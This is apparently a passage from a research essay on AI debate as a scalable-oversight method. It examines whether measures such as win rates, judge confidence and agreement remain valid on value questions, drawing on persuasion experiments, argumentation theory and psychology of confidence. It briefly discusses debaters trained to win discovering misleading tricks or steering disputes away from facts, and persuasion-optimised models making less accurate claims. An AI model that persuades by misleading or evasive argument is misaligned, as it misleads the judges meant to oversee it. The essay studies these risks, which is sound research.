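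The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Each judge first gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. They then took part in either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one copy. The AI systems could cite reference sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds before giving a final verdict. There were 448 sessions with each protocol.

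| | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after | Final gap between protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The 15.2-point figure for mainstream judges is the gap between their final accuracy in debate and in consultancy. About half of it comes from consultancy making their verdicts worse, so the figure overstates how much debate improved them. The 4.7-point gap for sceptics was not statistically significant. Nor was the difference between the two groups' gaps, so the experiment doesn't establish that debate's advantage depends on what judges believe.

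Debate helped both groups by almost the same amount, 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for sceptics. This is what we would expect from Coppock's work, and it is encouraging for anyone who hopes arguments can overcome opposed beliefs.

In consultancy, judges' accuracy seems to have fallen because they trusted the consultant too much, rather than out of loyalty to what they already believed. About three quarters of judges who began with the wrong answer changed their minds when the consultant argued for the right one, but so did about half of those who began with the right answer and heard the consultant argue for the wrong one. Mainstream judges were more easily misled, keeping a correct answer against a wrong consultant only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

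However, these claims may not have tested group loyalty much. Before hearing any arguments, mainstream judges were right 64% of the time and sceptics 61%. If people had answered as their group would, we would expect a much larger difference on claims that expert evidence had settled. Someone who believes masks work still has to work out whether cloth ones are worse than surgical ones, and a sceptic could accept that they are without giving up anything important. The experiment shows that debate can help people with opposed views on a subject, but many of their answers may not have signalled which group they belonged to.

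The researchers knew the answers, so we can check which measures would have ranked the two protocols correctly without using those answers. The next table includes some figures calculated from their results.

| Measure | Debate | Consultancy | Needs an answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 70.1% | 60.0% | Yes |
| Brier score of judges' confidence (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.335 | Yes |
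| Verdicts won by an AI adviser | 50% | 73% | No |
| Judges who changed their answer | 26% | 37% | No |
| Agreement with a standard AI judge | 67.9% | 52.2% | No |
| Agreement with an AI judge given the person's profile | 66.1% | 64.7% | No |

Debate has a clearly better Brier score than consultancy, whose score is worse than the 0.25 judges would have got by always answering 50%. If we didn't know the correct answers, confidence alone would have been a poor guide, because the confidence of mainstream judges who stayed wrong rose about twice as much under consultancy as under debate (20.0 points against 9.9).

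Win rates would have been useless for debate and misleading for consultancy. One of the two debaters always wins, so their average win rate is 50% however good the debate is. Consultants won 73% of verdicts, and did better with mainstream judges (78%) than with sceptics (67%), although mainstream judges ended up less accurate. An experimenter who preferred the protocol that changed more minds would also have chosen consultancy. Mainstream judges changed their answer in 38.3% of consultancies and 24.1% of debates, and sceptics changed theirs in 34.8% of consultancies and 28.2% of debates.

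Stability, meaning how often judges kept their first answer, would have correctly ranked debate above consultancy. But a protocol that taught judges nothing would have been the most stable. Stability gave the right ranking here because so many of the changes in consultancy were for the worse. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

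People also agreed more often with a standard AI judge that followed the same exchange in debate than in consultancy, by almost 16 points. That advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers gave the AI judge the person's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Among mainstream judges, agreement was then 67.2% in debate and 67.4% in consultancy, even though debate had left those people far more accurate. Two judges with the same beliefs may agree because they make the same mistakes, as most of Tom's group did when the debate misled them.

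The AI judges with human profiles judged debates more accurately than people did. They were right 77.3% of the time when the debaters didn't know the profile and 78.5% when they did. So debaters who knew a judge's politics either didn't try to use this to mislead the judge or didn't succeed. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and such training would encourage them to discover tricks like the one in the car ban example.

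### What makes AI systems persuasive on political issues

Much larger experiments have studied how AI systems persuade people about politics, but without an opposing debater. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed one or more of 707 political issues with an AI system that was trying to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

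Tailoring an argument to the person made little difference. The researchers gave some models the participant's earlier opinions, and sometimes their party and demographic details, but no method of personalisation added more than one percentage point to the effect. They also tried "moral reframing", presenting a policy in terms of values the listener already holds. This worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. These results don't rule out that appeals to party loyalty work, but they suggest that such appeals are not the easiest way for current systems to persuade people.

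Giving people more information worked best. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than the basic instruction, and models tended to be more persuasive in conditions where they made more checkable claims. The claims also became less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 466,769 claims using an AI system, and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

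Optimising for persuasion also reduced accuracy. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least twelve possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the system sent that reply. Across a small and a large open-source model, this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points on average and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In Khan and colleagues' debates, choosing the most persuasive of several arguments had made judges more accurate. But those debaters faced an opponent and could back up their claims with verified quotations from a story, while a system discussing immigration policy with one person had neither an opponent nor verified quotations.

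False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. When they controlled for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones was not associated with more persuasion. A model pushed to make many claims probably makes more false ones too. This is only slightly reassuring for someone using persuasiveness as a proxy for accuracy, since the most persuasive system may still be the least accurate.

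Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that people rarely noticed the difference. In four experiments with 6,923 participants, AI systems were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders they faced, including champion debaters. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters.

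Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Asking judges how informative or honest a debater was would therefore be a poor substitute for checking the facts.

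The AI was more persuasive than people with almost every kind of listener. The researchers divided participants in fourteen ways, including by politics, and the AI's advantage was significant in 45 of the 49 resulting groups, where it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. It was larger among people who had agreed less with the policy beforehand or knew less about the issue. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person. This supports Coppock's view that political opponents can be persuaded. It also means agreement across parties would not show that an argument was accurate, because whatever made these systems persuasive worked in nearly every group.

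When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If accuracy on a value question means matching what the judge would conclude on reflection, a verdict recorded just after a debate could be a poor guide to that conclusion. But participants may have forgotten good arguments as well as bad ones, so the fading alone doesn't show that their first reaction was a mistake.

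Both studies measured the accuracy of the claims people heard, not whether people ended up with the right opinion, which nobody could look up on most of these issues. An opponent with equal time might have exposed some of the false claims, or might have added just as many.

### Identity and value are different things

Most of this evidence is about political questions, so it isn't necessarily evidence about value questions in general. Some value questions don't involve anyone's group identity, and group identity can also be involved in questions that aren't about values.

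| | Answer doesn't signal a group | Answer signals a group |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | Do antibiotics cure bacterial infections? | Does a handgun ban reduce crime? |
| Value question | Should you tell a friend that you dislike her fiancé? | Should abortion be legal? |

Kahan and colleagues say that very few facts ever become symbols of a group, and that the American public is not polarised over antibiotics, for example. They also distinguish factual disputes from disputes about values.

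How strongly a question is tied to group identity can change with the setting. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (Pennycook, 2021) describes the pandemic as a natural experiment, because similar countries faced the same crisis without the extreme politicisation seen in the United States. Judges from two countries could therefore respond differently to the same debate about masks, even though the science is the same in both.

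If a proxy works for short stories but fails for abortion, the cause could be values, identity or both, and an experimenter would have to vary the two separately to find out. The COVID-19 experiment varied only the first row of the table. Its results give some reason to think debate can work despite opposed beliefs. They don't show whether debate helps someone decide what to say to a friend about her fiancé, a question on which party loyalty is unlikely to explain disagreement between judges.

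Identity may still be harder to deal with on value questions, where experimenters can't encourage judges to set loyalty aside by paying them for correct answers. It is also harder to say when loyalty is a mistake. If Tom misreads a table about handguns because he wants his party to be right, he has made an error whatever his values are. If he votes against the car ban because his party opposes it, the vote may conflict with everything else he cares about, but it could still be faithful to his values if standing by his party is one of them. An experimenter could learn something about which it is by asking Tom what he thinks of the ban before and after he learns which party supports it.

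## Do arguments about values have a structure that debate handles less well?

Even if no party has taken a position on the car ban, and Maya and Tom judge the debate patiently and without loyalty to anyone, the debate could still fail to help them. Irving and colleagues expected debate to favour true answers because each side can narrow the dispute. A debater attacks one part of the opponent's answer, the opponent defends that part, and they move to smaller and smaller claims until they reach one the judge can check. If Maya and Tom disagree only about how much freedom matters compared with health, there may be no such claim.

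### How narrowing exposes a false answer

The 2018 paper illustrates narrowing with prime numbers. Suppose the judge can add, and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check a thousand. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but Alice says there are 170. She also has to say how many fall in each half of the range, so she says 95 below 500 and 75 from 500 upwards. The judge can see that these add up to 170. Bob knows that the second figure should be 73 and challenges it. Alice then splits that range in half and claims 37 primes in the lower part and 38 in the upper. Bob challenges the 38, which should be 36.

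Two true parts can't add up to a false total, so at every step Alice has to put an error into at least one half. After about ten steps she is making a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 999 is prime. The judge finds that 999 is 27 times 37, and Bob wins. If Alice had said 168 and told the truth about each part, Bob would have lost at the last check whichever parts he challenged. For a billion numbers, the debate would take about thirty steps.

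The judge sees only one of the lines of argument the debaters could have followed. That is enough because an opponent who wanted to expose an error chose it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate with "factored cognition", in which a person breaks a difficult task into manageable pieces. Both methods work only if the pieces settle the whole and someone can recognise a correct piece. Debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment could meet the second condition fairly well by pointing to verified quotations.

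*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) states the advantage of the correct side as a theorem about games. The judge is a procedure $V$ that reads the question $x$ and the two debaters' contributions, $a$ and $b$, and outputs 1 if the first debater wins. The first debater's expected payoff is

$$\mathbb{P}[V(x,a,b)=1],$$

and the second debater's is 1 minus this. If the correct answer is yes, the first debater has a strategy that wins with at least some fixed probability, whatever the opponent does. The theorem concerns questions that have a correct answer before anyone starts debating. If Maya and Tom apply different standards, they are two different procedures, $V_{\text{Maya}}$ and $V_{\text{Tom}}$, and the same question gives two games that different answers may win.

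### When only the weights are left

Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives taxation as an example of a dispute with no facts left to check. One side wants higher taxes to promote equality, and the other wants lower taxes to promote enterprise. Both sides accept that each policy would have its claimed effect and that both effects are good, so they disagree only about which effect matters more.

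The car ban could come down to the same thing. Suppose both debaters accept that a ban would prevent 40 hospital admissions for asthma each year and add a million hours to travellers' journeys. If they had disagreed about either figure, they could have narrowed the disagreement by debating it hospital by hospital or street by street. Once they agree on both, division narrows the dispute a little further, to whether preventing one admission is worth 25,000 hours of extra travel. Maya thinks it is and Tom doesn't, and no document can show the judge which of them is right.

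This question is smaller than the original and may be easier for the judge, but the division may also have changed what is being asked. Unlike primes, delays may not add up in the same way for everyone. Taking 25,000 hours from one person would take almost three years of their life. Adding ten minutes to each of 150,000 journeys uses the same number of hours but would only mildly annoy a lot of people. A judge might think the first is worse than a child's asthma attack and the second is not. A debater could therefore change the verdict, without saying anything false, by choosing how to describe the lost time.

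Irving and colleagues thought narrowing a debate to one consideration would work perfectly when the judge can combine considerations by something like addition, but they weren't sure it would otherwise. Tom, for instance, might hardly mind losing the use of his car if good buses run, but mind a great deal if they don't. So a debater can't put a figure on his loss of freedom before settling whether good buses will run.

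A related problem comes from their rule that, to keep debates short, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments. This suits a mathematical proof, which fails if one step fails. But suppose the ban's defender says it would improve children's health and bring customers to the shops, and the opponent shows that the shops would lose customers. The health argument is unaffected, yet a judge who followed the rule might reject a ban that their own values support.

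The same thing can happen on factual questions when a conclusion rests on several weak pieces of evidence. For such cases, the 2018 paper suggests that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. Debaters on the car ban could similarly state how much each reason matters. But unlike stated confidence, which a judge can check against the evidence, the judge could check these statements only against their own sense of what matters.

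The 2018 design allows an honest answer to a question like this. A debater may say that the judge can't decide between Alaska and Bali because they are too different to compare. To defeat this, the opponent has to find an advantage of Bali that the judge considers comparable with some advantage of Alaska. On the car ban, the most useful thing a debater could tell the judge may be that the answer depends on whether preventing one admission is worth 25,000 hours.

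In most experiments, neither debater can answer "it depends", because the experimenters have assigned them opposing answers. The win rate therefore treats one answer as better even when "it depends" would have been the honest reply. Allowing that reply creates another problem, since debaters could give it to every question. Irving and colleagues expected researchers to notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but researchers might not notice when a debater who should have pleaded ignorance wins with a definite answer.

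### Attacks that succeed for one audience and fail for another

Bench-Capon's model formalizes the difference between factual and value disputes. It extends an earlier model by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, which contains only a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. In Dung's model, a defensible position is a set of arguments that don't attack one another and that counterattack every argument that attacks them.

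Take two arguments about the car ban:

- A: The city should ban cars, because the ban would save lives. (safety)
- B: The city should not ban cars, because the ban would restrict people's freedom. (liberty)

When two arguments, A and B, attack each other, a person using Dung's model can defend accepting either one. The survey *Value-based Argumentation* observes that in such dilemmas the model provides no reason to choose one over the other.

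Bench-Capon attaches a value to each argument, written $\mathrm{val}(A)$, and introduces audiences, which differ in how they rank the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience prefers the value of the argument under attack. Formally, argument $X$ defeats argument $Y$ for audience $j$ if and only if

$$X \text{ attacks } Y \quad\text{and not}\quad \mathrm{val}(Y) \succ_j \mathrm{val}(X),$$

where $\succ_j$ means "audience $j$ ranks higher than".

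Suppose argument A is based on safety, argument B is based on liberty, and each attacks the other. Maya ranks safety above liberty, so for her A's attack succeeds, B's fails, and she accepts A. Tom ranks liberty above safety and accepts B. They have heard the same arguments and agree about which attacks which, and neither has made a mistake in logic.

Now add a third argument:

- C: The ban would not save lives, because drivers would take longer routes past more homes and schools. (fact)

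C attacks A's premise. Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience has to rank first. He argues that people may choose between life and property, but that someone who denies a fact because of what follows from it has given up rational argument for wishful thinking. C therefore defeats A for Maya as well as Tom. With A defeated, no remaining argument attacks B, so they both accept it.

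The ban's defender might reply with a fourth argument, D, that traffic near homes and schools did not increase when the city closed its centre for a trial month. The table shows which arguments each judge would accept.

| Arguments in the debate | Maya (safety first) | Tom (liberty first) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| A, B and C | B and C | B and C |
| A, B, C and D, where D refutes C | A and D | B and D |
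| A, B, C and D, where C and D contradict each other and the evidence is unclear | A and D, or B and C | B and D, or B and C |

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, however they rank the values involved, and subjectively acceptable if only some do. In the second row, B is objectively acceptable, even though it is about liberty and one of the judges cares more about safety.

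Opposed audiences can also reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Bench-Capon takes an example from legal theory in which Hal, a diabetic, accidentally loses his insulin. Before he falls into a coma, he goes to the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, and he uses some of her insulin. One argument, based on the value of life, is that he was justified because people may use someone else's property to save themselves. The objection, based on property, is that he infringed Carla's rights. The reply, also based on property, is that he didn't if he compensates her. The last argument, based on life, is against requiring compensation, because nobody should have to die for being too poor to pay.

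People who put property first and people who put life first disagree about whether Hal must compensate Carla, but they agree that he was justified in taking the insulin. The first group thinks he must compensate her, and that doing so answers the objection about her rights. The second group doesn't think he has to, and rejects the objection because they think life matters more than property.

Someone might then argue that Hal put Carla's life at risk. Anyone who puts life first would have to reject his justification, unless Carla had plenty of insulin left. If Hal checked that she did, everyone again has to accept that he was justified.

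### What factual premises can settle

These examples suggest a reply to the objection that debate can't narrow a value dispute to something checkable. Most real arguments about values include factual claims, and debate may still help judges find out whether those claims are true. Someone who votes for the car ban because they wrongly believe it would save lives has made a mistake by their own standards, and an opponent can expose it just as they could expose a false claim about a story.

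Bench-Capon's rankings probably understate how much facts can settle. In his model, a judge who ranks safety above liberty prefers safety however few lives are at stake, but most people would trade some of one for the other. Suppose Maya would support a ban that caused up to 100,000 hours of delay for each hospital admission it prevented, and Tom would accept up to 5,000. If the true figure is 25,000, they disagree about the ban. If a debate showed that it was 2,000, both would support the ban, and at 200,000 both would oppose it. They disagree only when the figure is between 5,000 and 100,000, and a factual debate can help establish whether it is.

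Win rates could also remain somewhat informative. Suppose 60% of judges share Maya's ranking, 40% share Tom's, and the debaters dispute only whether the ban would save lives. Judges like Maya vote for whoever wins the factual point, while judges like Tom always vote against the ban, so they affect the win rate as loyal party voters would. If the debaters argue each side equally often, a debater who wins the factual point 90% of the time wins 74% of the votes, and more skilled debaters still win more often. If more skilled debaters also leave more judges believing the truth about the factual point, as they did in debates about stories, then fidelity rises along with the win rate.

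But this calculation assumes that debaters can change judges' minds only about facts. A debater who is losing on the facts can say that freedom matters more than a few hospital admissions, and the opponent can't refute this with a measurement. In the 2018 paper's account of ideal play, a debater who switches to a new argument has admitted defeat, but real judges may not treat it that way. If they don't, training that rewards wins might teach debaters to move a dispute away from the facts when the facts are against them. The win rate would then measure skill at shifting the dispute as well as skill at arguing the facts, and only the latter has any known connection with accuracy.

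Debaters can also dispute which values are at stake. Bench-Capon settles this in advance by assigning each argument one value. Verheij (2013), in *Arguments about Values*, extended the model so that people can argue about which values an argument promotes, and *Preference based argumentation* allows an argument to promote several. Suppose the ban's defender adds that closing the centre to cars would give children the freedom to cycle to school. This argument and B now both appeal to liberty, so each defeats the other for every audience. Maya still supports the ban. Tom was sure of his answer before, but he now has two defensible positions, and the model gives him no way to choose between them.

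The defender may have improved Tom's judgment by showing him something about freedom that he had overlooked. Or the defender may just have attached Tom's favourite value to a policy he would still reject if he thought about it longer. Either would raise the defender's win rate.

In the last row of the table, C and D contradict each other and the evidence doesn't settle which is true. Bench-Capon lets the person being persuaded believe whichever suits them, so Maya can keep supporting the ban by believing D. Bench-Capon therefore thinks a persuader should settle the factual disputes before arguing about values, or find an argument that works whichever way the facts turn out. If Maya's party supported the ban, this is also the case in which party loyalty could most influence her verdict.

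### How human and AI debaters use values

Each argument in the examples so far appeals to one easily identified value, but real debaters mix several. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how debaters combine values in debates on 60 topics, sorted into motions of fact, value and policy. For each topic, they took one human debate from a collection of Chinese debating competitions and had five AI systems generate debates on the same topic with the same number of turns. Four were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the fifth was built for debating.

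An AI system extracted the reasons each speaker gave and scored them for ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and self-direction (which includes freedom of choice). If $p_v$ is the share of a debate's appeals that go to value $v$, the researchers measure how widely the appeals are spread by their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

This is zero if every appeal is to the same value and largest if the appeals are split equally among all ten. They also measured stability, which is 1 if a side appeals to the same mix of values in every turn and lower if the mix changes. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest of the five AI systems.

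| | Fact motions | Value motions | Policy motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of values used, people | 4.45 | 5.25 | 4.95 |
| Number of values used, AI | 5.10–5.85 | 5.15–5.95 | 5.35–5.75 |
| Spread of values (entropy), people | 1.511 | 1.754 | 1.688 |
| Spread of values (entropy), AI | 1.684–1.763 | 1.672–1.800 | 1.699–1.794 |
| Stability between turns, people | 0.856 | 0.777 | 0.861 |
| Stability between turns, AI | 0.905–0.956 | 0.926–0.946 | 0.914–0.964 |

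People appealed to fewer values when debating factual motions than value motions. The AI systems appealed to a similarly wide range of values on all three kinds of motion, so the gap between AI and human debates was largest on factual motions. On value motions, two of the AI systems spread their appeals less widely than people did, and three spread them slightly more widely.

If AI debaters bring values into factual disputes more than people do, they may give judges more claims that nobody can check. That would also make the experiments on factual questions a little more like value debates than they appear. This is only a possibility, because these debates were on competition motions, with no text for judges to consult, and debaters who can quote from a story may behave differently.

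People and AI systems differed most in stability on value motions, where people changed their mix of values most from one turn to the next. People may have been answering what their opponent had just said, which narrowing requires, or they may have strayed from the point. Li and colleagues suggest that the AI systems' steadiness could mean either that they kept to a coherent position or that they adapted too little to the exchange.

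Within a single turn, the AI systems always spread their appeals to values more widely on average than people did (an entropy of 1.470 to 1.553, compared with 1.252). 120 members of university debating teams compared debates on the same topic without knowing who had produced them. When a comparison included a human debate, they judged the human debate to have a more focused set of values 74% of the time. GPT-5.4's debates scored slightly higher than the human ones for how clearly they expressed values. A speech that clearly appeals to five values may be harder to use than one that appeals to two when someone is trying to identify the one value comparison a dispute depends on.

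Li and colleagues did not measure judge accuracy, even on the factual motions. They say that their measures don't replace evaluations of factuality, persuasiveness or success in debate, and that a wide spread of values isn't necessarily a fault. The 60 topics are divided between three kinds of motion, so each average comes from a fairly small number of debates, all in Chinese.

### Answers that one person can demonstrate to another

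Psychologists have compared how groups discuss intellective and judgmental tasks. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) define an intellective task as one with a "demonstrably correct answer within a verbal or mathematical conceptual system". Judgmental tasks, such as questions of taste or ethics, are at the other end of the scale, and nobody can demonstrate a correct answer to them. Groups working on intellective tasks often follow a pattern called "truth wins", in which one member who has understood the problem persuades all the others.

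Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested whether good arguments cause this. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. The students then read an argument from an earlier participant. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one changed their answer in 18 of 40 cases, while students who had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one changed theirs in none of 35.

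A larger online experiment, with 215 people, used a logic problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say there isn't enough information, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But if she is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her, so the answer is yes either way. After reading this argument, 39% of the people who had given the usual wrong answer changed their minds. The argument for the wrong answer persuaded none of the 19 people who had understood the problem.

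The researchers also changed the question so that the same argument no longer worked, and only one person in 26 accepted it. People were therefore responding to the argument's logic and not just its wording. Debate needs arguments to persuade more people when they are correct, as this one did.

When students in Switzerland discussed the same problem in small groups, the share who got it right rose from 22% to 63%. In all eleven groups where at least one member had solved it beforehand, the whole group adopted the right answer, even though the most confident member in four of those groups had started with a wrong one. Trouche and colleagues left out another group, which had rejected the right answer because widowers and people in civil unions might be neither "married" nor "not married". Even this proof worked only for people who agreed on what those terms covered. Maya and Tom would likewise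 have to agree on how to compare health with freedom before either could prove anything to the other about the ban.

Kaplan and Miller (1987) studied how discussion works without such a proof. They asked mock juries to set damages in a civil case. Some juries set compensation for the injured person's losses, which is closer to an intellective task, and others decided how much to punish the defendant, which is closer to a judgmental one. Jurors discussing compensation relied more on facts and arguments, while those discussing punishment relied more on normative influence, meaning pressure to go along with what others in the group wanted or approved of. If people discuss the car ban the way jurors discussed punishment, more agreement among them may only show that they gave in to this pressure.

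However, some factual questions also have answers that are hard to demonstrate. Trouche and colleagues place general-knowledge questions nearer the judgmental end, although such questions have correct answers. For example, someone who knows the capital of a remote country can assert it in a discussion but can't prove it to the others. Trouche and colleagues cite Koriat (2012), who showed that, on questions of perception and general knowledge, researchers can reproduce the result of a group discussion by adding up the members' individual answers, weighted by confidence.

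Even in arithmetic, groups sometimes reject a right answer that one of their members has found. Trouche and colleagues gave three problems to 151 French ten-year-olds. On two of them, the right answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 groups where at least one child had found it. On the third, about a stamp collector's profit from a series of trades, it prevailed in only 8 of 13, and confident children often won with the wrong answer. In an earlier experiment, pairs of adults worked on easy mathematical problems. When the more confident person was wrong, the pair still adopted that person's answer in 7 of 12 cases.

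Judges may also lack the concepts they need to recognise a correct argument. In one study that Trouche and colleagues discuss, thirteen-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after talking about it, perhaps because the arguments for the wrong answer were more convincing to anyone who didn't know the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation. An AI system explaining advanced science to a lay judge could face the same difficulty, even when the question has a definite correct answer.

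Success in debates about short stories may therefore be a poor guide to some factual questions too. A value question that depends on a checkable premise may be more like those debates than a disputed point of physics is. An experimenter deciding where to rely on a proxy would need to ask what the judge can check, as well as whether the question is about values.

Discussion may also be better at exposing errors than at establishing truths. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared groups of four with four people working alone on problems that required finding a hidden rule. The groups matched the best of the four individuals at rejecting implausible hypotheses, but only the second-best at finding correct ones. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' debates about programming also benefited mostly by approving fewer wrong answers. A debate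 over the car ban could similarly convince both Maya and Tom that new buses won't replace every car journey, without proving to either of them whether the city should ban cars.

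## Which patterns from factual questions also appear where no answer is known to be right?

The best reason to expect a proxy to transfer from debates about short stories to debates about values is that the same person can judge both, even though the debates may be structured differently. When a judge reports 80% confidence in a verdict, or gives the same verdict again a week later, some mental process has produced that confidence and stability. If the same process operates whether the person is judging a fact or a policy, their confidence should behave the same way in both cases.

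Several psychologists have proposed that people use the same processes to work out facts and to decide what they prefer. Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, tested whether this holds for confidence. In his experiments, people answered two-option questions alone, so the results concern what confidence measures before any debater tries to change it.

### Where confidence comes from

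In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), Koriat compares a person answering a question to a statistician drawing a conclusion about a large population from a small sample. Suppose someone asks Maya whether she would rather buy groceries at a supermarket or a market. She may remember her last shopping trip, notice that it is a hot day, or recall that the market doesn't sell some things she needs. She has no time to go through everything she knows about shops, so she considers a few thoughts and chooses whichever option most of them favour.

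Koriat and Adiv (2011), in *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments*, simulated a simple version of this process on a computer:

1. Considerations come to mind one at a time, at random, from all those the person associates with the question.
2. Each consideration counts as one vote for one of the two options.
3. The person stops after seven considerations, or earlier if three in a row favour the same option.
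4. The person chooses the option with more votes.
5. The more one-sided the votes, the more confident the person feels.

If $\hat p$ is the share of votes for one option and $\hat q$ the share for the other, they measure how one-sided the votes are by

$$1-\sqrt{\hat p\,\hat q}.$$

Three votes to none gives 1, and four votes to three gives about 0.51.

Suppose 70% of the considerations Maya could think of favour the supermarket. In the simulation, she chooses it 86% of the time. The rest of the time, an unusual sample of considerations leads her to choose the market, but she is unlikely to feel sure about it. If she always thought of exactly seven considerations, at least six would favour the supermarket 33% of the time, and at least six would favour the market only 0.4% of the time. She should therefore feel more confident when she gives her usual answer than when she gives the other one.

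The same reasoning applies to a group of people who draw on mostly the same considerations. Those who give the popular answer should be more confident than those who give the unpopular one, even if nobody knows how anyone else answered.

None of the five steps involves checking whether a consideration is true. Koriat argues that people's confidence depends on how reliably they would reach the same answer again, even though they think of it as an estimate of whether they are right.

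### When most people are wrong

In the 1970s, Koriat asked people to match pairs of words from unfamiliar languages with pairs in English. For example, they had to say which of "chou" and "mei" means "beautiful" and which means "ugly". They were right 58% of the time, a little better than chance, perhaps because certain sounds suggest similar meanings to everyone. Oddly, they also seemed to know when they were right. Their accuracy rose from 54% on answers they called wild guesses to 66% on the answers they felt surest about.

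He then repeated the experiment with many pairs that most people match wrongly. On those pairs, people felt more confident about wrong answers than about right ones. Their confidence seemed to track which answer was popular, and in the first experiment the popular answer had usually been right.

*Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) found the same result with general knowledge questions. Koriat asked 41 psychology students 105 two-choice questions and deliberately included misleading ones. The students rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. The last column of the table gives the average correlation between a student's confidence and whether the student was right.

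| Questions | Number | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most students right | 35 | 80% | 67% | 0.47 |
| Most students wrong | 13 | 66% | 70% | −0.24 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 65% | 64% | 0.04 |

On the thirteen misleading questions, the students were right only 23% of the time but 69% confident on average. Selecting better-informed judges would not have solved this, because students who scored above the median showed the same reversal. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* (Koriat, Undorf and colleagues, 2020) reports that the pattern has appeared in about twenty tasks.

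Whether an answer was correct may still have affected confidence. Koriat compared the misleading questions with thirteen others on which equally large majorities had been right. Students who chose the popular answer were more confident than students who didn't, by 15.8 points when it was right but only 4.8 points when it was wrong. If confidence depended on popularity alone, we would expect the two gaps to be about equal. The comparison covers only thirteen questions of each kind, but it suggests that people may have some sense of when a popular answer is wrong.

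Confidence is still somewhat useful on factual questions. Even though many of the questions were misleading, the average correlation across all 105 was 0.24. Most everyday questions aren't designed to mislead, and people have usually learned things that point towards the right answer. Someone guessing which of two cities is larger may remember that one has a famous football team, which larger cities are more likely to have.

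### Preferences, attitudes and personality

In *Confidence in Personal Preferences*, Koriat (2012) asked 41 students 60 questions about their own tastes, such as whether they would rather adopt a dog or a cat, or go jogging or swimming. They answered every question five times, over two days that were a week apart, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a sixth round, they predicted which option most of the students would choose.

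Even on matters of taste, students who chose the more popular option were more confident on average. In the first round, their average confidence was 82.1, compared with 76.7 for students who chose the other option. The difference was in this direction for 44 of the 59 questions that Koriat analysed.

Unlike the other rounds, the sixth had questions with correct answers, because Koriat knew what most of the students had chosen. On the 49 questions where the usual prediction was right, more confident students were right more often (an average correlation of 0.46). On the other ten, where the usual prediction was wrong, more confident students were wrong more often (−0.30). The reversal from the general knowledge test therefore also appeared with questions about preferences once the answers could be checked.

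Koriat and Adiv found a stronger version of the pattern with social and political attitudes. Seven times over two days, they asked 41 students whether they were for or against 50 things, including the death penalty and legal abortion. Average confidence was 77.8 for majority opinions and 62.3 for minority ones. Average confidence was also higher on issues with larger majorities (a correlation of 0.79).

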